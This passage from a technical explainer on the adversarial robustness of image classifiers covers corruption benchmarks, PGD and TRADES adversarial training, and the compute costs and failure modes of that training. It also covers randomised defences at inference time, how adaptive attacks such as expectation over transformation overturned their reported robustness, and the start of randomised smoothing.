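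Training on noise can fail even when the noise closely matches the target corruption statistically. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), training on noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as simulated fog reduced accuracy on foggy images. The paper suggests that networks can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but that fog mainly alters coarse patterns, which carry most of the information in photographs. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also finds that robustness to fog and contrast changes is harder to improve than robustness to noise and blur.

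The main counterargument is that large and varied pretraining narrows the gap. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) accept this only in part. Web-scale image collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with such distortions. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The best of 58 models performed about as well as the best of 19 people on three of the distortions and far better on the other three. This is good evidence that large models can handle some unfamiliar distortions.

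Li, Klein and colleagues found that a large model with web-scale pretraining still became much more accurate after further training on the exact distortions used to test it. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on photographs covered with stickers of other images. A developer who knows that a camera will be used in fog should therefore train on realistic fog, even with a large pretrained model, but should not expect the gain to extend to rain.

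### High corruption scores, almost no robust accuracy

These methods give little protection against changes chosen to fool the model. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models trained on augmented data, first on random corruptions and then against a 20-step gradient attack. The attack could change each input value by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

| Training method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255 |
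|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.6% | 8.7% |
| Cutout, which blanks out part of each image | 74.1% | 4.0% |
| AugMix | 87.6% | 13.2% |
| PixMix | 90.5% | 17.9% |

On ImageNet, the same limit reduced the accuracy of every method they tested to zero.

Training averages the loss over random alterations, which almost never point in the direction that does the most damage, so that direction hardly affects the loss. As with the linear cat-and-dog classifier, a deliberately chosen change has a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. Training can therefore make noise harmless while a chosen change can still flip most answers.

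Augmentation also doesn't produce a certificate. Low loss on a finite number of altered copies proves nothing about changes that were never sampled. Bishop's penalty doesn't provide a certificate either, because it limits the average gradient over the data and sets no upper bound on how far the output can move for any one input. An evaluation of an augmented model should therefore include a gradient attack as well as the corruption benchmark. A 20-step attack takes only about 20 forward and backward passes per image, and it is usually enough to find changes that make these models fail.

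## Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs the gradient attack during training. For each batch, the software searches for the allowed change to each example that most raises the current model's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples. On CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the best models now classify about 75% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, while ordinary models classify almost none correctly. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and it usually lowers clean accuracy.

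### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

minimise over the weights: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the largest loss at x + δ, over every δ in the perturbation set ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the network as it stands. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the results of that attack.

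For a neural network, both the inner maximization and the outer minimization can only be approximated. Mądry and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem for the outer minimization. If the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth, the gradient of the loss at that worst input, with the input held fixed, shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. Training can therefore find the altered input and then take a normal gradient step on it. The theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because the loss of a real network is not smooth everywhere and real attacks miss the exact maximum, but the loss on attacked examples fell steadily in their experiments.

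The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name, it climbs the loss.) With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input value by a small step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original, so that it sits exactly at the limit. This is the projection.
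5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255.

### Projected gradient descent by hand

A model with two input values is enough to show why several small steps can beat one large one. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the two values, with ε = 3 and α = 2. Suppose the correct class leads the other class by this margin:

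margin = 10 − 4δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁δ₂

The model is correct when the margin is positive, and the loss rises as the margin falls. Raising δ₁ always lowers the margin here because 4 + δ₂ stays positive. The attacker should lower δ₂ when δ₁ is below 1 and raise it when δ₁ is above 1. The attack starts from the unaltered input to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step | Start (δ₁, δ₂) | Directions that raise the loss | After a move of 2 | After projection | Margin |
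|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | up, down | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | 4 |
| 2 | (2, −2) | up, up | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | −2 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | up, up | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | −6 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | up, up | (5, 4) | (3, 3) | −8 |

The one-line attack of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single full-size step, which would land at (3, −3). The margin there is 4, so the model would look safe. PGD changes direction after its first step and finds an error on its second. It ends at (3, 3), the worst point in the set, and training would then adjust the weights to raise the margin there.

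PGD is not guaranteed to find the point with the highest loss on a real network. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, and conjectured that other gradient attacks would rarely do much better. They acknowledged that their results do not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

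They also found that the network has to be large. Small networks that could learn the task from unperturbed images predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

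The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that some allowed change would flip. For the 100 animal photographs in the first section, the clean error is 8% and the boundary error lies between 27% and 44%. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

loss = difference between f(x) and y + β × largest difference between f(x) and f(x + δ), over every allowed δ

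The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises the model if an allowed change moves its prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. The weight β, which appears in the paper as 1/λ, controls how much stability counts compared with clean accuracy. Unlike ordinary PGD, the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the input, because the second term has a gradient of zero at the original input.

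Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255):

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and reduces clean accuracy by 5. If all errors are equally harmful, the first increase is worthwhile when attackers alter more than about 19% of inputs, and the second when they alter more than about 47%. Few systems face that many attacks, so a high β makes sense mainly where an error caused by an attacker is much more harmful than an ordinary one.

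### What training costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, and an attack of K steps adds K of each. Bartoldson and colleagues measured compute in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training iteration takes about 3 units, because its backward pass takes twice as much compute as its forward pass. An attack step takes only 2, since it needs the gradient for the input and not for the weights. With a ten-step attack, TRADES uses 20 units for the attack, 1 for the clean prediction and about 6 for its final loss, which makes 27 in total, or nine times the compute of ordinary training. By the same count, plain adversarial training with seven attack steps takes about 5.7 times as much compute as ordinary training, and with one step it takes about 1.7 times as much.

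Memory also limits adversarial training of large models. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the weights in an image transformer received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting those weights to zero reduced robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, whereas zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.5%. They then adversarially trained pretrained networks by updating only about 5% of the weights. On the largest plain transformer they tested, this outperformed full adversarial training under all four attacks. The method saves memory but not computation, because the backward pass still calculates every gradient.

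### Sudden collapse and slow overfitting

Single-step training takes less than a third of the computation of seven-step training, but it can fail abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network's loss becomes curved so that the single step leads to an input the network still classifies correctly, as in the two-value example, where the one-step attack stops at a margin of 4 while the worst point has a margin of −8. Accuracy on one-step examples jumps, often towards 100%, while accuracy under a multi-step attack falls to nearly zero, sometimes within a single pass through the data. A developer who plots only one-step accuracy will mistake this failure for an improvement.

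Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure in 2017. At large ε, networks trained on one-step examples did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. At small ε the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation set, so one step comes close to what PGD finds. As an example of how misleading a one-step test can be, they cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, although an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture uniformly grey.

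Later shortcuts are designed to keep most of the saving in computation. According to Wang, Ding and Wang, GradAlign adds a penalty to make single-step training more stable, and FreeAT uses the same backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. With any shortcut, developers should regularly run a short PGD attack on held-out images and save the weights often enough to restore a version from before a collapse.

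Ordinary robust overfitting is slower and also affects multi-step training. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, but accuracy on attacked held-out images peaks, often soon after the developer lowers the learning rate, and then gradually falls by several points. Accuracy on clean held-out images may still be improving, so developers can't use it to detect the decline. The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the peak, identified on images outside the final test set. More varied data also helps. Bartoldson and colleagues showed their networks almost every generated image only once, and found that overfitting began sooner when the images were of lower quality.

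### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2017, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. TRADES raised the twenty-step figure to 56.6% in 2019. These results predate AutoAttack, which usually gives lower robust accuracy.

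Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024, up from the previous best of 71.07%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size and amount of data. The formulas showed that earlier teams had used networks that were too large and trained them on too little data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation as an earlier one with 267 million, scored about one point higher and needs less than a third of the computation to run.

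The formulas also predict that robust accuracy on this task will level off near 90%, however much computation developers use. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from the team's largest run, but scaling up alone is clearly a poor plan. Part of the remaining error comes from the attacked pictures themselves, about a tenth of which no longer fit their label. When the team removed the pictures that people could not reliably recognise, their model's score rose to 79.49%. This correction is also rough, since the three human judges were all members of the team.

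The best figures on the RobustBench leaderboard are slightly higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% for ImageNet at 4/255. Both models use MeanSparse, a step applied after adversarial training that removes small variations in a network's internal features. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better models may exist.

### More data, real and generated

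Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and the extra pictures do not need labels from people. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested a method called robust self-training. The developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled pictures and uses it to label the others. Adversarial training then uses both sets. With 500,000 additional pictures, the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

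| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy, which a higher β cannot do, but they improved robustness only when training included an attack.

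Since then, developers have largely turned to pictures from generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues got their best result by training on 500 million samples, with one real picture for every seven generated ones, which came from a pool of 300 million. Another of their networks was trained only on generated pictures and still reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, above the previous record. The quality of the generated pictures also matters. According to the formulas, network size and data should increase at about the same rate with the better generators, but with the worst one, more of any extra computation should go to a larger network because additional pictures add less.

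### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel calculated the difference in clean accuracy for all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards, using several ordinary models as references. Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model shows how much clean accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing robustness, while comparing it with an ordinary model of the same design comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method.

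| Task and limit | Robust models | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to same design | Most robust model: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 points | −4.0 points | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.9 points | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points | 78.8% / 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 points | −14.0 points | 75.1% / 44.8% |

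The same-design column includes only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an ordinary result for that design. For 94 others, the closest available result came from a related design. Including them changes the CIFAR-100 gap to −17.5 points.

Even the comparisons between exactly matched models probably understate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The ordinary ImageNet models used for reference were trained with the original recipes, and a modern recipe alone adds about five points to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were also trained on additional data, which would have improved an ordinary model too.

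The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. But a small gap in accuracy can still mean a large difference in the number of errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures and the best ordinary model 0.5%, so even without an attack, users of the robust model would see nearly thirteen times as many mistakes.

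The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation set. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture. Under a search over such changes, its accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 0.2% for a network trained the ordinary way. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 95.0% instead of 94.6%. A developer whose specification lists rotations may therefore get robustness without losing clean accuracy.

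### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In a numerical version, one input feature, always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 1,000 other features is only weakly correlated with the label, with a mean of 0.1 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features gives 99.9% accuracy, but an attacker who can change each value by 0.2 can shift every mean to 0.1 in the wrong direction, reducing accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% with or without the attack, so gaining the last 5 or so points of clean accuracy means relying on features that the attacker can reverse.

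In an even simpler example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, and the label alternates from one strip to the next. An attacker can always fool a classifier that labels every clean input correctly, because every input is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can raise its error rate.

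Raghunathan and colleagues object that these tasks don't resemble image recognition. If people cannot see the allowed changes, then a person is both an accurate and a robust classifier, so such a classifier exists. This argument is strong when the changes are very small. It is weaker at 8/255, because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

If a good classifier exists, something else must stop training from finding it. Nakkiran (2019) blamed models that are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) summarise the result in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* as showing that there is a task on which no linear classifier can have both low clean error and low robust error. The small networks that Mądry and colleagues could not train against PGD fit this explanation. But Raghunathan and colleagues point out that modern networks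 can memorise even random labels, so a lack of flexibility cannot be the full explanation.

Their own explanation is limited data. They show that even correct extra examples can increase a model's error. Suppose the true rule is y = 4x₁ + 0x₂, and the training method always picks the smallest weights that fit the data. With no information about either weight, it picks (0, 0). After one correct example, x = (1, 1) with y = 4, it picks (2, 2). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If x₂ typically varies much more than x₁, the predictions get worse overall. With enough examples the problem disappears, because only the true weights fit them all.

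The experiments partly support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled data. For small ε, PGD with robust self-training even beat ordinary training on clean pictures. At ε = 8/255, however, a gap of 3.4 points remained after adding 500,000 pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues' best model still misclassified 6.3% of clean pictures after training on hundreds of millions of generated ones. These results do not refute the explanation, because generated pictures are an imperfect substitute for real ones, but developers cannot count on more data to eliminate the loss of clean accuracy.

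Some of the loss in clean accuracy may come from the training recipe. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and singled out the training images for which a change of just 0.8/255 could flip the model's prediction. Using weaker attacks on those images hardly affected the final robustness, and attacks of a suitable strength raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the model much less robust.

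Morris and colleagues study how far the boundary between two classes moves when a classifier that can take any shape minimizes robust error instead of clean error. If the clean-error boundary is smooth, it moves by at most a constant times ε, and if it has corners, by at most a constant times √ε. They show that these rates cannot be improved. The proof of the bounds assumes, among other things, that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other as an input moves away from the clean-error boundary.

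This result supports the optimistic side for flexible models and small changes, and it does not contradict the earlier examples. The constant depends on the task, and in the alternating strips the task changes with ε, so no single constant applies. The theorem also limits the distance between the two boundaries, not the loss of clean accuracy, which depends on how many inputs lie between them. Morris and colleagues extend the theorem to finite data, but the number of examples they require grows like 1/ε raised to a power of at least 1.5 times the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so no dataset could be large enough. The trade-off therefore seems avoidable in principle for sufficiently small changes, but anyone building a system today can expect to lose several points of clean accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ limits.

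### Other norms, larger changes and proof

Training against one perturbation set does not ensure robustness to another. Mądry and colleagues tested their models at other values of ε. Accuracy held up or improved below the training value, but on handwritten digits it dropped sharply soon after ε passed the training value of 0.3. Changing the norm causes a similar problem. The usual ℓ2 limit allows a single value to change by far more than 8/255, and training at ℓ∞ 8/255 includes no changes that large.

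Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalist++* that robustness drops sharply when the training and test norms differ, and that improving robustness to ℓ∞ attacks usually reduces robustness to ℓ2 attacks. They train three copies of a network, one each on clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks, and regularly average the copies' weights. This gave a better balance than earlier methods, but every norm in the specification still needs its own test. Language models need a different search for attacks, because an attacker replaces whole words instead of changing numbers slightly.

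Adversarial training does not produce a certificate, because PGD finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues describe a low worst-case loss as a guarantee, which it would be if the attack always found the true maximum. On handwritten digits, their model's accuracy was 93.2% under 40 PGD steps from one random start and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starts, with the same weights and ε. A developer who needs a proof has to use a separate method to bound the loss over the whole perturbation set, and usually has to train the network with that method in mind.

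## Randomising inputs at inference without a proof

A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can randomly alter each input before the classifier receives it. Several popular methods do this without producing a certificate, and most of them are far less robust to attacks than they appeared in their first tests.

### Three procedures and their cost

Test-time augmentation alters inputs at inference in the same way that data augmentation alters them during training. The software makes several copies of a photograph, each with a random crop, flip or small rotation, runs the classifier on each copy and averages the predicted probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives three copies probabilities of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.45 for "panda", and the remaining probability to "bear". The average for "panda" is 0.58, so the system answers "panda", although a majority vote would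 have given "bear".

Random resizing and padding needs only one copy of each image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a version for a network that normally takes 299 × 299 pixel images. It rescales each image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a blank 331 × 331 frame.

Purification is meant to remove an attacker's changes before the input reaches the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. DiffPure adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's changes while leaving the main content visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. The cleaned image usually differs from the original.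 According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers mostly smooth an attacker's changes instead of reversing them.

| Method | Work per answer |
|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation, 10 copies | 10 classifier passes |
| Random resizing and padding | 1 classifier pass, on an image with 23% more pixels |
| Purification, 100 steps | 100 denoising passes and 1 classifier pass |
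| The same, averaged over 50 purified copies | 5,000 denoising passes and 50 classifier passes |

Some purifiers take several hundred steps. Taking fewer saves time, but *ADBM* (2024) found that this considerably reduced both the clean and the robust accuracy of DiffPure with its usual random sampler. With another sampler, DDIM, taking fewer steps hardly affected robustness and reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

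The main attraction of these methods is that they leave the classifier's weights unchanged. A developer can also download a pretrained diffusion model, provided it was trained on images similar to the classifier's. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a purifier trained on photographs of food. The classifier's robust accuracy was 7.7%, compared with 35.5% when the purifier was trained on CIFAR-10.

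### Why early tests misled

If the system alters its input at random, projected gradient descent computes the gradient for a different random draw at each step. Much of the movement cancels out, so the attack fails even when a harmful change exists.

The remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over k random alterations t₁, …, tₖ before each step:

gradient to follow ≈ (1/k) × [gradient of the loss at t₁(x) + … + gradient of the loss at tₖ(x)]

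Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 0.2 across draws, with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is Gaussian, a single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. The attacker needs to know how the system makes its draws, but not which draw it will use.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied this and related techniques to nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported robustness, without proof, against attackers who know the weights. Seven defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which are missing, misleading or random. The attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

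Random resizing and padding was among the six. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under an attack that averaged over a few fixed patterns, and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". But an attacker can sample a few of the 12,528 combinations of size and position at each step instead of trying them all. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% with changes of at most 0.031 per value, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the system ten times out of ten. Averaging gradients also defeated random cropping and rescaling, which is closely related to test-time augmentation.

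Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Two examples are that a one-step attack works better than a many-step one, and that raising the limit on perturbation size doesn't help the attacker. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is not proof, because the five signs do not cover every case. Only testing a defence with a well-designed adaptive attack gives good evidence of whether it is sound.

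### Diffusion purification under exact gradients

Purification was harder to test because computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which normally means keeping all the intermediate results in memory. Early evaluations therefore approximated the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) was an early re-examination of these tests and recommended more reliable ones.

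One common approximation treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this works against JPEG compression and blurring, which change a picture only slightly, but not against diffusion models, which noticeably change even clean pictures. Du, Hill and Cai found that a CIFAR-10 classifier with DiffPure had 86.1% robust accuracy under this approximation but 41.8% with exact gradients.

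The attacks computed exact gradients by saving only the image between purification steps and recalculating the rest when needed, which roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. They averaged over 20 random draws at each attack step, and the final test averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purified copies.

| Purifier | Data and ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, earlier attack | Robust accuracy, exact gradients |
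|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.3% | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Another diffusion purifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.9% | 67.7% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based purifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 85.7% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| DiffPure with a ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 77% | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 81% | 44.4% | 34% |

The energy-based purifier moves an image, with some noise, towards what is typical according to a learned score. The ImageNet results for exact gradients come from 100 pictures, so each is uncertain by eight or nine points either way, and the drop in the last row could be small. The CIFAR-10 results are much more certain because they come from 510 pictures. They also agree with other work. *ADBM* measured 45.8% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 in 2024, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the original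 gains as overestimated.

Unlike random resizing, DiffPure keeps some robustness under a correct attack. But the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models have about the same clean accuracy as DiffPure, reach about 75% robust accuracy, and need only one pass per answer. A buyer who can choose the model has little reason to prefer purification as a defence against attackers.

Newer results still need careful reading. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers and that PGD with averaged gradients is a more effective attack, but it reports results under a full-gradient version of AutoAttack to allow comparison with adversarial training.

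### Can a random classifier beat every fixed one?

Even if early tests were wrong, randomness might still help in principle. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. They prove that, for any deterministic classifier in a two-class task, some random mixture of classifiers does better. The proof assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, for example because more alterations raise the risk of detection. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% accuracy under attack for a mixture of two networks, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

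A small example shows how choosing between classifiers at random can help. Two classifiers both correctly label an input "cat". The first errs if an attacker raises the first input value by at least 0.8, and the second errs if the attacker raises the second value by at least 0.8. The attacker's change can have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. That is enough to fool either classifier, but fooling both with one change would take a norm of √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13. Under attack, each classifier alone therefore always mislabels this input, while a system that picks one by coin toss is right half the time.

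Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this into an exact formula:

error of the mixture under attack = average error of its members under attack − average gap

For each input, the gap is the share of members that an attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single change can fool at once. In the example, it is 100% − 50% = 50%. A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the average member's error minus the best member's error. Adding a weak classifier can therefore make the system less robust.

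This happened to the kind of mixture that Pinot and colleagues proposed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) built one from two small networks and measured 61.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD on the averaged loss. An attack designed for mixtures, which targets the members in turn, reduced this to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network. The cat example also shows why averaging failed. The averaged gradient points equally in both directions, so the attack changes the input by (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither classifier, whereas a change of (1, 0) fools one of them. Expectation over transformation can therefore also overestimate robustness.

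With two classes, some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as the random one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this by replacing the random choice with a threshold. When a coin toss picks between two classifiers, it can be replaced by a rule that outputs "cat" if either classifier does, or by one that outputs "cat" only if both do. The coin toss's error under attack is exactly the average of these two rules' errors, so the better rule does at least as well. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, the equivalent rule outputs "cat" if the share of noisy copies labelled "cat" exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule is randomised smoothing when the threshold is one half.

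The result fails with three or more classes. Take three equally common pictures, a cat, a dog and a fox, and suppose an attacker can turn any two of them into the same blurry picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to choose one label for each blurry picture, so it can protect at most one of the three animals, and its error under attack is at least 2/3. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels is right half the time on each animal, so its error is 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several distributions where randomising gives a significant gain and identifies three conditions that the data must meet.

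In this example, randomness helps only because the allowed changes can make different animals look identical. If the allowed changes are too small to do that, a perfectly robust deterministic classifier exists in principle, although training may not find it. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that adding random noise to an ordinary image classifier will make it resist attacks.

### Unstable answers and repeated tries

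A randomised system can give different answers to the same picture, which is a problem for a hospital that has to explain a diagnosis. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that an attacker only has to resubmit the same file and read the label to get another chance. If the system labels an altered picture correctly with probability p on each try, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.95, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 tries and an 8% chance of surviving 50.

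An operator can prevent this by using the same noise for every query. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) recommends this for critical decisions and proves that, with enough fixed draws, performance is likely to stay close to that of the random version. Lucas and colleagues tested fixed noise on DiffPure, whose accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed patterns, and 67% with one. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. Some of the 21-point difference between fresh noise and one fixed pattern may reflect the attack's difficulty with fresh noise, given how much exact gradients later lowered DiffPure's results.

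Randomness also makes tests hard to reproduce. Du and colleagues ran the same attack on DiffPure three times with the same 60 pictures. With one purified copy per picture, robust accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 copies, it ranged from 55% to 58%.

Testing errors can also make a defence look too weak. If a tester stops at the first wrong answer, one chance error counts as a successful attack. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, reportedly left DiffPure with 46.9% accuracy, but accuracy was 61.6% when Du and colleagues tested 50 purified copies of each picture it had altered. A tester should therefore save the altered pictures, run each one many times and report the number of runs. Retesting is quick compared with the attack. For the energy-based purifier, it took 27 seconds per picture, while a full evaluation took 13 minutes.

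### When these methods are still useful

Random corruption involves no attacker searching for the worst case, so hidden gradients don't matter and an ordinary test on corrupted pictures is valid. Averaging over several crops or denoising runs can help because the correct results may outweigh the wrong ones. But purification lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Du and colleagues used was 95.1% accurate on them without DiffPure, 89.0% with one purified copy and 93.3% with 50. A developer should compare the system with and without the method on both clean and corrupted pictures, using the corruptions in the specification.

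Random answers can also slow down an attacker who can only send queries and compare the system's scores for slightly different inputs. If the random variation in a score is ten times as large as the difference the attacker is looking for, the attacker has to average about 100 repeats of each query to reduce the variation to the size of that difference. An attack that normally needs 1,000 queries might then need 100,000, enough for an operator to notice and block it.

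This protection depends on the operator enforcing a query limit, which also restricts repeated tries. It does not stop an attacker who has the model's weights, or one who prepares altered pictures on a similar model and submits only the finished ones. Athalye and colleagues recommend assuming at least that attackers know the model's design and training method and can send it queries.

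## Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing also runs a classifier on noisy copies of each input but, unlike random resizing or purification, it comes with a theorem. If one class wins a large enough share of the vote over the noisy copies, no change to the input smaller than a known ℓ2 length can make another class win. The theorem assumes nothing about the network's design, so it also applies to very large networks and to ones that the operator can only query.

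### The theorem

With f for the base model and g for the smoothed model, the vote has a simple formula:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is highest

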